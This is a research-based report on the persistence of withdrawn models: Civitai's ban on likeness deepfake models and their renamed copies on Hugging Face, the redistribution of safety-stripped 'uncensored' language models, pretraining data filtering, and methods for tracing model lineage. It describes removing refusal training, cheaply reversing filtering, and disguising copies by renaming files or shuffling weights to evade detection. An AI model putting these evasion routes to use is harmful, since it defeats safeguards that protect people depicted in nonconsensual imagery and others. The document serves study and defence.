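The objection to Stable Diffusion 1.5 is moral, so testing can't resolve it. The campaigners in IEEE Spectrum argue that any use of the model, even for innocent pictures, harms the children whose abuse images were in the training data. They want hubs to remove such models and refuse to host them again unless someone has rebuilt them without that material. On this view, a community mirror continues the harm, and inconvenience to users doesn't justify it. Defenders of the mirrors can reply that the weights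 are already on many computers, so removing them from one site mainly disrupts researchers and artists. That is a fair point about how much removal achieves, but it doesn't address the moral objection to hosting the model.

Runway could have avoided some of the disruption, whatever its reason for withdrawing the model. The derivatives that failed to load in Diffusers needed only the settings from its repository, not the weights. It could have deleted the weights, left the settings in place and added a short note explaining its decision.

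## Where did the likeness models go after Civitai banned them?

In May 2025 Civitai, the hub that kept Stable Diffusion 1.5 after Runway withdrew it, banned likeness models, derivatives that generate pictures of a particular real person. Civitai removed at least 50,000 of them, and by July a journalist had found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face. Nobody has traced the rest, but there is good evidence about whom the models depicted, how people copied them and how hard the copies were to find.

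### Who was in the models

Two teams counted Civitai's likeness models a few months before the ban. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and December 2024. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, found that 33,804 of the site's 221,304 adapters, or 15%, had a "person of interest" flag in Civitai's data in January 2025. The two counts use different labels and almost agree, so they are probably about right for labelled models. Neither includes unlabelled models.

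The "Celebrity" tag was often misleading. One model with the tag was of a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) reports that Civitai also hosted models of completely private people.

Hawkins and colleagues read the names and descriptions of 15,349 of the more popular derivatives of Stable Diffusion and FLUX on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 were likeness models, and 96% of those depicted women. None of the descriptions they examined mentioned consent.

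Wagner and Cetinic tried to count the different people the models depicted. They extracted names from the file names and had three language models identify each person, keeping a result only if at least two gave the same name and country and all three gave the same gender. This left 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group, and among the women, adult performers were second. The method only recognises people with a public record, so it misses private individuals, who are also the least likely to be able to pay for help getting fake images taken down.

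Civitai's rules had prohibited sexual images of real people on the site but allowed models that reproduced their likenesses. Maiberg found that users downloaded these models, combined them with pornographic ones on their own computers and posted the results elsewhere. Even perfect enforcement of the image rule would not have stopped people from using models from Civitai to make such images.

According to Hawkins and colleagues, some likeness models could be made with only about 20 photographs and 15 minutes of training on a consumer computer. Half of the 2,804 accounts that had uploaded likeness models had uploaded only one, but a few had uploaded many, including one that had uploaded 975. People probably didn't make them mainly for money, since users had tipped the makers about $1,500 in total, or roughly four cents per model.

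### Payment companies and the ban

Civitai had already tried a narrower ban in August 2024, when it prohibited requests for real people in the system that let users offer small payments for models or images they wanted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 requests from October 2023 to January 2025. Of these, 323 were for the likeness of a real person, including 289 for women and 31 for men. Such requests continued after the ban, and some were still on the site when the researchers wrote their paper. In four cases the requester claimed that the pictures would be of themselves or their spouse, which nobody could check.

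Card payment processors had more influence. Under pressure from them, Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content in April 2025. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that it also stopped people from earning money with content about real people and made that content harder to find. These changes did not satisfy the site's card processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that Civitai lost the processor in May and said it would pause card payments from the 23rd.

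The full ban came on 22 May. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of every model and image based on a real person, however innocent. The ban covered private individuals as well as celebrities, and also film characters if they looked like the actor.

Civitai gave two reasons for the ban. One was the law, including the Take It Down Act, an American law, signed that week, against nonconsensual intimate images. The other was that new payment companies would not continue negotiating until Civitai made the change, which it had to finish within the week. The payment companies' demand explains the timing better, because 404 Media had been reporting on the abuse since 2023 and Civitai had kept the models until it was about to lose its income from cards.

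This kind of pressure works on businesses that sell things, but it has little effect on people who copy models and give them away, because they have no card payments to lose.

Civitai's announcement said that the models would stay available "to the uploader for a short period of time", which gave their makers a chance to save them. Other users had no such promise, but there had been warning signs for weeks. A group began organising on the chat service Discord to archive the site's models before the full ban. When Civitai announced the ban, members of a Telegram channel for nonconsensual pornography urged each other to download as many likeness models as they could.

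Maiberg reports that models disappeared sooner than the archivists expected, and that one archivist said "many thousands" could not be backed up. Civitai could have prevented more of the copying by removing the models when it announced the April changes, but their makers would then have had no warning.

There is some evidence of an earlier rush. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) studied image generators made for purposes, mostly sexual, that the main hubs prohibit or restrict. Some of their data comes from an index, a website that lists models from many hubs and links to copies of the files. Of the models in the study that reached this index in April 2025, 79% arrived on the 24th, the day after Civitai changed its rules. Wang and colleagues suggest developers were reacting to the change. But the index collects its entries from other sites, so its operators may have imported a large batch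 that day.

### Copies without names

The archivists uploaded many of the models to Hugging Face under names like "Test model". According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, the pages gave no sign of whom the models depicted, so someone who searched Hugging Face for an actress's name would not find these copies of her model.

The archivists kept the names on a separate index, probably the one that Wang and colleagues studied. It linked each model's old identity on Civitai to its new location on Hugging Face. People who knew about the index could find and use a model of a particular person, while a moderator looking only at Hugging Face would see thousands of nearly blank pages.

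Wagner and Cetinic gave 404 Media a list of the models that Civitai had deleted, with each model's name, former address and file hash. Renamed copies still had their old hashes, so 404 Media could check the list against the index, which gave the copies' locations. It found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face. Hugging Face has the files, so it could compare their hashes with the list without using the index.

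The archivists could have made the copies harder to trace by altering the files. That would also have made the copies less useful, because the archivists' index identified models by hash and an altered file would no longer have matched its old entry.

### What does 5,000 out of 50,000 mean?

404 Media attributes the figure of 50,000 to Wagner and Cetinic's research. Both teams counted only about 34,000 likeness models at the start of 2025, but Hawkins and colleagues found almost 2,400 new ones in December 2024. At that rate, Civitai would have had about 45,000 by the time of the ban, and unlabelled models could account for the rest.

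The copies that 404 Media found equal about a tenth of the models removed, but the share that survived is unknown. The search used one index and covered one host, and the archivists were still finding and uploading models when the article appeared. Copies of some of the other 45,000 may have been on other sites, in private groups, or on Hugging Face without an entry in the index.

Copies on people's own computers are almost certainly much more common. Likeness models on Civitai had been downloaded an average of 433 times each by the end of 2024. A few popular models raise that average, and some obscure ones may have disappeared, but it would be surprising if everyone who downloaded a typical model had deleted it.

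A low share of public copies can also understate the risk to each person depicted, because many had more than one model. If a woman had four, and each had an independent one-in-ten chance of reappearing in public, the chance that at least one would reappear is 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). For a film star with dozens of models, at least one public copy would be close to certain.

### What was still there in 2026?

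Hugging Face removed some of the models after journalists pointed them out. In July 2025, more than a week after 404 Media's article, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the models were still online. One was designed to make sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager in its sample pictures. It had been on the site for almost five months, so it predated Civitai's ban. Hawkins and colleagues had already found nearly 200 likeness models on Hugging Face in 2024, so the migration added to an existing problem.

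Transformer sent Hugging Face links to the models in its article, and the company removed some of them. It did not ban the most prolific uploaders, one of whom mentioned the archiving project on their profile. Hugging Face said it was always working to identify content that broke its rules and asked people to report any they found.

By June 2026 the model of the teenage-looking actress was gone. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that most of the uploaders still had accounts, though some or all of their content had been removed. Another user was hosting more than a dozen adapters for making fake nudes of political figures, including members of Congress and a senior judge.

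The file names of the political-figure adapters revealed their purpose, as did those of many adapters Transformer had found a year earlier. Hugging Face could have found these adapters by searching file names, so the archivists' uninformative names only partly explain why it failed to remove likeness models.

Wang and colleagues provide the broadest count, with data up to the end of May 2026. They found 23,947 models for prohibited or restricted purposes across eight sites, but only 935 that they classified as likeness models. The low number isn't evidence that most likeness models had disappeared, because the researchers started by searching for 99 keywords, such as "nudify". They could easily miss a model whose page gave only an actress's name, and would have missed one called "Test model".

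The index had 8,318 of the models in the study. Civitai had removed 997 of these (12%), but people could still reach them through the index. This 12% is close to the one-tenth from 2025 by coincidence, since the earlier figure measures the copies found against everything Civitai had deleted. The 12% also covers all kinds of prohibited models, not just those of real people.

Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the files behind the index to 942 Hugging Face repositories belonging to 424 accounts. About 80% of the repositories had no description or an empty one. Hugging Face relies heavily on reports from users, and few people will report a page if they can't tell what is on it. But a small team could check 424 accounts by hand.

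Deleting whole repositories would be quicker but would inconvenience other users. Two of the repositories contained the same 9,982 files, and the researchers had identified only 365 of these as models for prohibited or restricted purposes. Some of the others may be harmful models that the keyword search missed, but many could be harmless. Deleting only one of the two repositories would also have left every file available in the other.

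### What changed for the people depicted

The ban made likeness models much harder to find. Civitai had 12 to 13 million visitors a month in late 2024, according to Ghosh and colleagues, and anyone could search it for a person's name. After the ban, people had to know about the index or belong to a group that shared the files. One prolific maker of nonconsensual images complained on Telegram that the removal had really affected them. This is one person's complaint, and nobody has measured whether people made fewer images, but it suggests that the ban inconvenienced even someone with experience and contacts. Casual users probably had even more trouble getting the models.

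The loss of names also made the copies harder for victims to find. A woman who suspected that Civitai hosted a model of her could search for her name and ask the site to remove it. The same search on Hugging Face could return nothing even if a copy was there under another name, so she would have no page to report. Unless she knew about the index, she might wrongly conclude that the model was gone.

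Deleting a model doesn't remove images people have already made with it or stop anyone from training a new one. Wang and colleagues found 16 models of online content creators that, according to their descriptions, were made with pictures from the creators' own social media accounts. Maiberg points out that a site can't automatically recognise a model of someone who isn't famous, so Civitai's ban is hardest to enforce for private individuals.

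Private individuals are also at risk from image editors, which don't need a likeness model and can alter a single photograph of anyone by following a written instruction. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined such editors on Hugging Face's Spaces, a service that lets people run AI models in a web browser. They gave nine leading image-editing models an AI-generated picture of a person and a simple instruction to undress them, and seven did. The researchers also looked at the code of popular Spaces for various generative tasks, and only 3% showed any sign of checking the results for prohibited content.

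To see what people wanted from image editors, the researchers set up their own. It accepted a picture and an instruction but always returned an error message, so it produced no images. In a week it collected 1,081 different requests, 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise someone in the picture, and 95% of those people were women. About 53 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor.

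Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a minimum for such tools, because they had not advertised theirs as suitable for sexual images. But the figure could just as easily be too high, because people who want to undress someone may try unfamiliar editors until one works, while people who want to remove a background have plenty of well-known tools. The researchers also couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people and how many were AI-generated. Even if the true share is much lower, the experiment shows that people use ordinary-looking editors to make sexual images.

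Only 3.6% of the requests involved a recognisable person. Civitai's likeness models were mostly of women with some public profile, because makers needed enough photographs of the person and usually wanted others to download the model. Someone using an image editor needs only one photograph, which can be of a classmate or colleague, and doesn't create a likeness model that a hub could delete.

A host can still test the editors themselves. In August 2026, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically checks whether a Hugging Face Space can produce nonconsensual intimate images, and used it to find some that could. This check doesn't depend on names or file hashes, so it could also protect people moderators wouldn't recognise.

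## Why do models with their safety training removed outlast their sources?

Developers train most large language models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has a model's weights can remove that training. The resulting models, which their makers usually call "uncensored", can stay available after the maker's page disappears because other people have already repackaged them. Nobody has measured how often that happens.

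### From producer to application

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, is the most recent survey of how these models spread. The company searched Hugging Face for repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026, using keywords in English, Chinese and Japanese. It also collected everything from 15 accounts it already knew to be prolific. GPT-5 sorted the resulting 17,727 repositories into categories and rejected about 30% as irrelevant. The other 12,360 were 3,471 original safety-stripped models, 8,164 compressed copies of such models, 547 merges and 178 datasets.

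Suppose a hobbyist removes the safety training from Heron and publishes the result as Heron-Free. 10a Labs would call the hobbyist a producer. A redistributor quantizes Heron-Free so that it runs on an ordinary laptop. Someone adds it to a local-model registry, such as Ollama's library, where users can download and start a model with one command. Finally, a programmer builds an application on it, such as a chatbot. If the hobbyist's page then disappears, the chatbot keeps working.

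10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers of safety-stripped models, 61% of whom had published only one. It found almost as many redistributors (1,011), but three of them made 52% of all compressed copies. The largest, mradermacher, takes requests from users. Only 24% of producers also redistribute. A redistributor only needs to find a model's public page and doesn't have to know its producer.

Models with their safety training removed still answer most harmful prompts after they are compressed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of how criminals use these models, found in a small test that compressed versions answered 68% of harmful prompts, compared with 72% for the models they came from.

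To find applications, 10a Labs searched GitHub and narrowed 44,705 candidate repositories down to 1,643 that use or recommend a safety-stripped model. Of these, 43% mention Ollama in their instructions, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. 30% of the applications use a single family of models, which Ollama includes in its library. Removing a model from Hugging Face may therefore have no effect on many of the applications that use it.

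10a Labs classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous. Lin and colleagues judged only 14 of 229 GitHub applications (6%) to be malicious. They searched GitHub for the names of particular models, and two security professionals reviewed the results by hand. 10a Labs also searched for terms describing applications, which could have turned up more of the openly malicious ones, and it did not measure how often its classifications were wrong. The true share is uncertain, and neither figure measures how many people use the programs. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 GitHub stars in total, or roughly seven each.

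### Is 2.4 copies per model typical?

10a Labs reports that redistributors repackage each original an average of 2.4 times (8,164 compressed copies of 3,471 originals). One producer, huihui-ai, made 192 of the originals, which account for roughly 1,800 of the copies, or about nine each. Without huihui-ai, the average falls to 1.9 (about 6,364 copies of 3,279 originals).

Neither average shows how many originals have no copies, and the paper doesn't give that number. If redistributors make 24 copies of one model and none of nine others, the ten models average 2.4 copies each, but deleting the originals would still eliminate nine of the ten. Some redistributors take requests from users, so they probably copy popular models many times and skip most of the obscure ones.

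The average has other problems. Two compressed versions of one model count as two copies if they are in separate repositories, even if the same account made both. A copy made in 2024 of a model from 2023 could also be counted, although the original is too old to be included. Both would make the average too high. The average could also be too low, because redistributors may have copied some of the newer originals after the researchers stopped collecting data. More than 40% of the originals were less than five months old at that point, because producers published about 89 a month until late 2025, when removing safety training became easier, and about 338 a month after that.

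### Do people use the repackaged copies?

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that redistributors matter so much. Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories of modified language models on Hugging Face, which belonged to 1,303 accounts and had 43.1 million downloads by September 2025. Quantized (compressed) models made up 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of the downloads. On these figures, most users downloaded the full-size model, and the compressed copies were mainly backups.

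The 10.1% figure for quantized models' share of downloads is almost certainly too low, because it conflicts with another figure in the same paper. The redistributor mradermacher alone had 21.5% of all downloads, and 10a Labs credits it with more than a third of all compressed copies. All seven of its models that Sokhansanj tested have names ending in "GGUF", a file format used mainly for quantized models. He probably identified quantized models by their names and tags, and counted those without a clear label as full-size. If most of mradermacher's downloads were of quantized models, the true share is probably at least a fifth.

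The three studies also differ on the share of repositories that are compressed copies, which is 75% in Lin and colleagues' set of 11,598 models, 66% in 10a Labs' data and 47.5% in Sokhansanj's. This is partly because they counted different things. 10a Labs looked for models whose safety training had been deliberately removed. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which would also find models that still refuse dangerous requests. Lin and colleagues counted any model without adequate safeguards, including some that had never had any. Their most downloaded "uncensored" model, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral 7B, an ordinary base model. Their download figures are therefore weak evidence of demand for models with their safety training removed.

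All three studies identify models mainly from their descriptions, but two also tested how some of the models behave. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. The 84 models that Lin and colleagues had classed as uncensored answered 69% of harmful prompts, compared with 23% for 22 ordinary models. The labels are therefore mostly accurate, although many of these models still refuse some requests.

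A few accounts get most of the downloads of safety-stripped models. In Sokhansanj's data, the top five accounts had 60.6% of downloads and the top 20 had 85.8%. (His abstract attributes the first figure to the top 5% of accounts, which would be about 65 accounts.) These models are also a small part of the hub. All 8,608 repositories together had only slightly more downloads than one popular ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

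### What happened when Triangle104 disappeared?

10a Labs concludes that removing a producer's models "does not meaningfully reduce availability". Its example is Triangle104, the second-largest redistributor, which chose models to convert by looking for words such as "uncensored" in their names and descriptions. After the researchers collected their data, the account and all its models disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs doesn't say who removed them. It says Triangle104's 936 repackaged models "continue to persist as downstream copies across the ecosystem", but reports no new search for them.

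The example doesn't fit the conclusion either, because Triangle104 was a redistributor, and the loss of its account can't show what happens when a producer's page disappears. Its 936 models were downstream copies, about 11% of all those 10a Labs found, and they disappeared from Hugging Face with the account. The producers' originals probably stayed up, as did other redistributors' versions of some of the same models. It is unknown how many of the 936 were available elsewhere in compressed form.

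The conclusion about producers may still be right for popular models. Microsoft's withdrawal of WizardLM 2 had little effect on people who wanted it, and withdrawing huihui-ai's models, which have nine copies each on average, would probably have little effect too. But deleting a model that nobody has copied removes it from public view.

Lin and colleagues have better evidence that copies spread beyond Hugging Face. They searched five other hosting sites for the 11,598 models in their study, matching author and model names, and found 3,826 (33%) on at least one. Most were on OpenCSG or ModelScope, where the pages listed Hugging Face as the source. The search would have missed any renamed copies. They also did not check whether these sites delete a model when Hugging Face does, so the 33% doesn't show how many models would remain available after Hugging Face removed them.

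A proper test would have to start before the removal. Researchers would list every model in an account about to close and look for other copies on Hugging Face, in Ollama's library and on other hubs. Copies compressed by different redistributors would have different file hashes, so the researchers would also need lineage records or a way to compare weights. They would repeat the search a week, a month and six months after the removal, and check that the copies they found could be downloaded and run. Download counts from before and after the removal would help show whether users had switched to another copy or given up.

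Researchers would also need a comparison group of similar models from accounts that stayed open, since some models disappear anyway. At the weekly rate Chen and colleagues found across the whole hub, 8 or 9% would be gone in six months, although Ajibode and colleagues found far fewer losses among language models with a known base. If 80% of the models from the closed account were still available in compressed form after six months, compared with 90% of the comparison group, the closure would have made about one model in ten unavailable in that form. Researchers would have to test producers and redistributors separately, because closing one kind of account may have a much larger effect than closing the other.

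### Would it help to remove the redistributors?

10a Labs calls redistributors the "narrowest point" in the supply chain. A hub could review three large accounts much more easily than 1,055 producers, and closing those three would remove half of the known compressed copies. This would immediately affect people who can't quantize a model themselves.

The effect might not last, because other accounts could take over. Quantization is largely automatic, and Hugging Face offers a service that does it. An account called TheBloke made many of the most popular quantized models, both ordinary and safety-stripped, but Sokhansanj reports that it has become less active. Quantized copies kept appearing, and another account, mradermacher, now dominates. TheBloke wasn't banned, though, and its successors had no reason to fear a ban. A hub that kept closing such accounts might discourage new ones, or drive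 them to sites with looser rules.

Closing whole accounts would also remove many ordinary models. RichardErkhov, the third-largest redistributor, has published more than 26,000 models, of which 10a Labs counted 364 as safety-stripped. Closing that account would remove about 70 other models for each safety-stripped one. 10a Labs puts the safety-stripped share of the account's output at 6%, but its own counts give 1.4%, so its figures for other accounts may be wrong too. It puts the share at 80% for mradermacher and 45% for mlx-community, which has about 4,000 members. Some users of ordinary models depend on these accounts because the original developer never published a version small enough for their computers.

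Hubs could instead ask large redistributors to stop converting models with their safety training removed. Triangle104 used keywords to find these models, and a redistributor could use the same keywords to skip them. Producers would soon leave the keywords out, but that would make their models harder for users to find.

A rule against all safety-stripped models would also affect lawful uses. Security researchers want models that will discuss attacks, and novelists want ones that will write violent scenes. Lin and colleagues say that most of the 229 applications they found had benign purposes, and in 10a Labs' data, 16% of applications process documents. One commercial AI service commissioned a safety-stripped model, which redistributors then copied 73 times. The malicious applications are still harmful, but these lawful uses are a good reason for any rule to begin with models built or advertised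 for a harmful purpose.

### Can developers build in safeguards before release?

A takedown removes copies one page or account at a time, but a safeguard in the weights is copied along with them. Refusal training is a weak safeguard because it leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. Filtering the training data is meant to keep that knowledge out. If Heron never learned much about dangerous pathogens, Heron-Free and every quantized copy would answer questions about them but could not give useful information.

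In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, about 8% of the documents. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful to bioterrorists, and about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on the missing material. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

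Attackers can get around filtering without training the model further. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models could use it to answer the questions. A second safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination of safeguards they tested held up when an attacker both trained the model further and supplied the text. They point out that someone who can find the right document could also just read it, so the model may not help much.

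Based on the hardware O'Brien and colleagues used, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that ten thousand steps of training would cost only about $50. This assumes the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to use it.

Maiwald and colleagues found similar evidence in their own experiment with protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The team trained models of up to 3 billion weights with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the larger models worse at several tasks involving viral proteins and barely affected the rest. Training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance for less than $80 in computing, even for the largest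 model. The cost rose with model size, so it could become a serious obstacle for much bigger models, but nobody has tested that.

More precise methods make filtering harder to undo. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, despite the worry that a model can't learn to refuse questions on a subject it doesn't know.

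Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents and then, at regular intervals during training, used some of them to make the model's predictions about medicine worse. Their largest model, with about 1 billion weights, needed 2.1 million tokens of further training to match an unfiltered model on medical papers, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. But that was still only about 0.01% of the amount used to train the model originally.

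Once one person restores the missing knowledge and publishes the result, redistributors can copy it like any other model, and nobody else has to repeat the work. Filtering therefore works best when the material needed to reverse it is hard to obtain. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most dangerous data, or to the models themselves.

Filtering also seems to work better against complex harms, such as help with developing weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The update adds that the coding skills that make a model useful to programmers can help hackers too, and a developer can hardly filter those out. Most of the applications that 10a Labs found are for things like unrestricted chat, role-play and cybersecurity, which filtering for dangerous biology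 would not affect. Filtering cannot help with models that are already public, because developers have to filter the data before training.

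## Can derivatives be traced after the original is gone?

Suppose the laboratory withdraws Heron because of a dangerous flaw, and a moderator later finds a model called Sparrow on a page with no description. The moderator can often tell whether Sparrow was copied or derived from Heron, but usually only if someone kept Heron's weights or a record made from them.

The moderator can look at the parent tag on Sparrow's page and at the model's file hashes, weights and outputs. Each of these is harder to defeat by changing the model than the one before it, but also harder to collect and interpret.

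### Parent tags and file hashes

Anyone can read a parent tag without downloading the model, but the tag shows only which parent the uploader named. Declared parents are usually correct, but many derivatives have no tag. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found that over 60% of models on Hugging Face had no information about their ancestry. Someone who wants to hide a derivative can also delete the tag in seconds, so a missing tag is not evidence that a model is original.

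A tag is also less useful once the original has disappeared. If Sparrow's page still names "BirdLab/Heron", the moderator knows what to look for but has nothing to compare Sparrow with.

A matching file hash is much stronger evidence, because it all but proves that two files are identical, whatever their names. To compare hashes, the moderator needs Sparrow's file and a stored hash of Heron's. A hub can safely keep the hash after deleting the weights, because it is a few dozen characters long and nobody can rebuild the model from it. Journalists used a list of hashes to find renamed copies of Civitai's deleted likeness models. But quantization, fine-tuning, merging and saving the same weights in another file format all change the hash, so a mismatch doesn't rule out that Sparrow was derived from Heron.

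### Comparing weights

Fine-tuning starts from the parent model's weights and usually changes them only slightly. Models trained separately from scratch start from different random weights and end up with very different ones, even if their developers used the same design and data. Someone who has the weights of two models can therefore compare them for signs that they are related, without the uploader's help.

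Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen's method, MoTHer, reconstructs whole family trees in this way. It first measures the distance between every pair of models. For models u and v with L layers, the distance is

d(u, v) = (1/L) Σ |uₗ − vₗ|

where |uₗ − vₗ| is the straight-line distance between the two models' weights in layer l. In a tree of 21 models, this distance matched the number of steps between two models almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99). For models made with LoRA, the researchers instead counted the independent patterns of change in each layer, because a narrow adapter can produce only a few.

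Distance can't show which model came first, since it is the same in both directions. For that, MoTHer uses extreme weights, which tend to become more common while a developer trains a general model and rarer during fine-tuning. It measures them with a statistic called kurtosis,

k = mean((w − μ)⁴) / (mean((w − μ)²))²

where w is a weight and μ is the average weight in the layer. The fourth power makes a few extreme values count heavily. If one of two related models is a fine-tune of the other, the one with the higher kurtosis is probably the parent. A program then chooses the links that keep the total distance small and agree with these directions as far as possible.

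On sets of 105 vision models, MoTHer got 83% to 100% of the links right, depending on how the researchers had fine-tuned the models. It also recovered three of the four links among Stable Diffusion versions 1.1 through 1.5. Quantizing half the models barely affected its accuracy.

MoTHer did much worse when another team tested it. In *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025) ran it on sets of 10 base models with 12 descendants each, so each set had 120 true links. Their scores imply that MoTHer found 98 of the links when the descendants were successive snapshots of one training run, 11 when they differed in the random numbers used in training, and none when they differed in the procedure for adjusting the weights. Its accuracy was still about 99%, because almost all of the possible links between 130 models don't exist. A program that reported no links would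 have scored slightly higher than MoTHer did in the worst case.

Weight distance was still a good guide to a model's family. In the same collection, base models were on average more than eight times as far from each other as from their own fine-tunes. It was difficult to work out which models descended from which within a family.

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem by adding a third model from the same family, called a witness. By analogy, a parent stands at a street corner while one child walks a kilometre east and another a kilometre north. From the corner, the children are in directions 90 degrees apart. From the eastern child, the parent is due west and the other child is north-west, only 45 degrees apart. The parent sees the other two in less similar directions than either child does.

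For models A and B and witness W, the method calculates the cosine of the angle seen from A,

(B − A) · (W − A) / (|B − A| |W − A|)

and then does the same from B. The model with the lower result is probably the parent. In the street example, the cosine is 0 from the parent and 0.71 from the child. Among real language models, the averages were 0.023 and 0.553, because separate fine-tunes usually move the weights in almost unrelated directions.

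On 176 language models from 16 families, this rule identified the parent in 95.3% of parent–child pairs with one witness, and in 99.4% when the researchers averaged over all available witnesses. MoTHer's kurtosis rule was right 74.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The new rule also worked on models stored at 8 bits. It usually identified a merge of two siblings as a descendant of their common parent, but it can't identify which models were merged.

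The test families came from parents declared on Hugging Face, so the 95.3% applies to models whose uploaders weren't hiding their origins. The method also assumes the models are already known to be related. If Heron is gone, a search for the root of its family will still pick one of the surviving models, because it always chooses the one with the lowest score.

### Disguised weights

An uploader can disguise a model's weights without changing the model's outputs. The units inside a layer can be in any order, so the uploader can rearrange them, along with their connections, to move the weights to different places in the file. *FNF* (2026), a paper on another way to fingerprint models, states that rearranging the units defeats simple comparisons of weights.

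*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the same renumbering to test whether two models are related. The test shuffles one model's units many times and checks whether the real order matches the other model better than the shuffled orders do. For models trained separately, the real order should match no better than any other. The test identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models. One of these models was Llama 2 after training on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the original amount. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was derived from Meta's Llama 2 70B.

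This first test fails if the uploader has shuffled the units. A second version avoids this problem by matching units that behave alike before comparing the models. It also works on models with different designs, and could identify which layers Meta had reused from Llama 3.1 8B in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. That is useful for derivatives such as SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers expanded Mistral 7B from 32 layers to 48. *FNF* notes that most fingerprinting methods can't handle such a change because they require both models to have the same structure.

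Other recent methods compare what happens inside two models as they process text. One of them, TrFP, gave similarity scores close to 1 for every fine-tuned model tested in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), and its scores stayed stable when researchers removed parts of the models. These methods need access to both models' internals, so they can't be used if Sparrow is available only through a website.

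### Testing outputs

Anyone who can send Sparrow questions can test its outputs. The tester starts from a null hypothesis, for example that Sparrow has no connection with Heron. They then calculate a statistic, a number that should be unusually high if the hypothesis is false. The p-value is the probability of getting a number at least that high if the hypothesis is true. The tester rejects the hypothesis if the p-value is below a threshold chosen in advance. With a lower threshold, the test flags fewer unrelated models (false positives) but misses more real derivatives.

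The simplest approach is for the developer, before release, to plant a secret phrase that makes the model and its derivatives give a particular reply. These fingerprints don't always survive fine-tuning. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning completely erased one, Chain&Hash, and made a version of another, IF, unreliable. But in *DNF* (2026), IF still worked every time after fine-tuning. Both papers promote rival methods, and their disagreement suggests that whether a fingerprint survives depends heavily on the details. A developer also can't add a secret phrase to copies that people have already downloaded.

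*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary training leaves a fingerprint based on the order of the training data. Language models remember text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on, and fine-tuning doesn't entirely remove the difference. If the laboratory trained Heron on passages in random order, an unrelated model should not tend to assign higher probability to the later passages than to the earlier ones.

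The null hypothesis is that Sparrow is independent of Heron's training run. The tester takes a sample of Heron's training passages and measures the probability Sparrow assigns to each one. The test statistic is the rank correlation between these probabilities and the passages' positions in training. This correlation is usually small, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. A correlation of 0.01 can't be distinguished from chance with 1,000 passages, but it is ten standard errors from zero with a million.

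The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tunes of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. The p-value was at most about one in 100 million for all but six. The weakest results came from the smallest Pythia derivatives, and three of these had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. Someone may therefore be able to evade the test, but perhaps only by damaging the model. The test also suggested that a Pythia model many researchers use was trained on a different version of the dataset from the one listed in its documentation.

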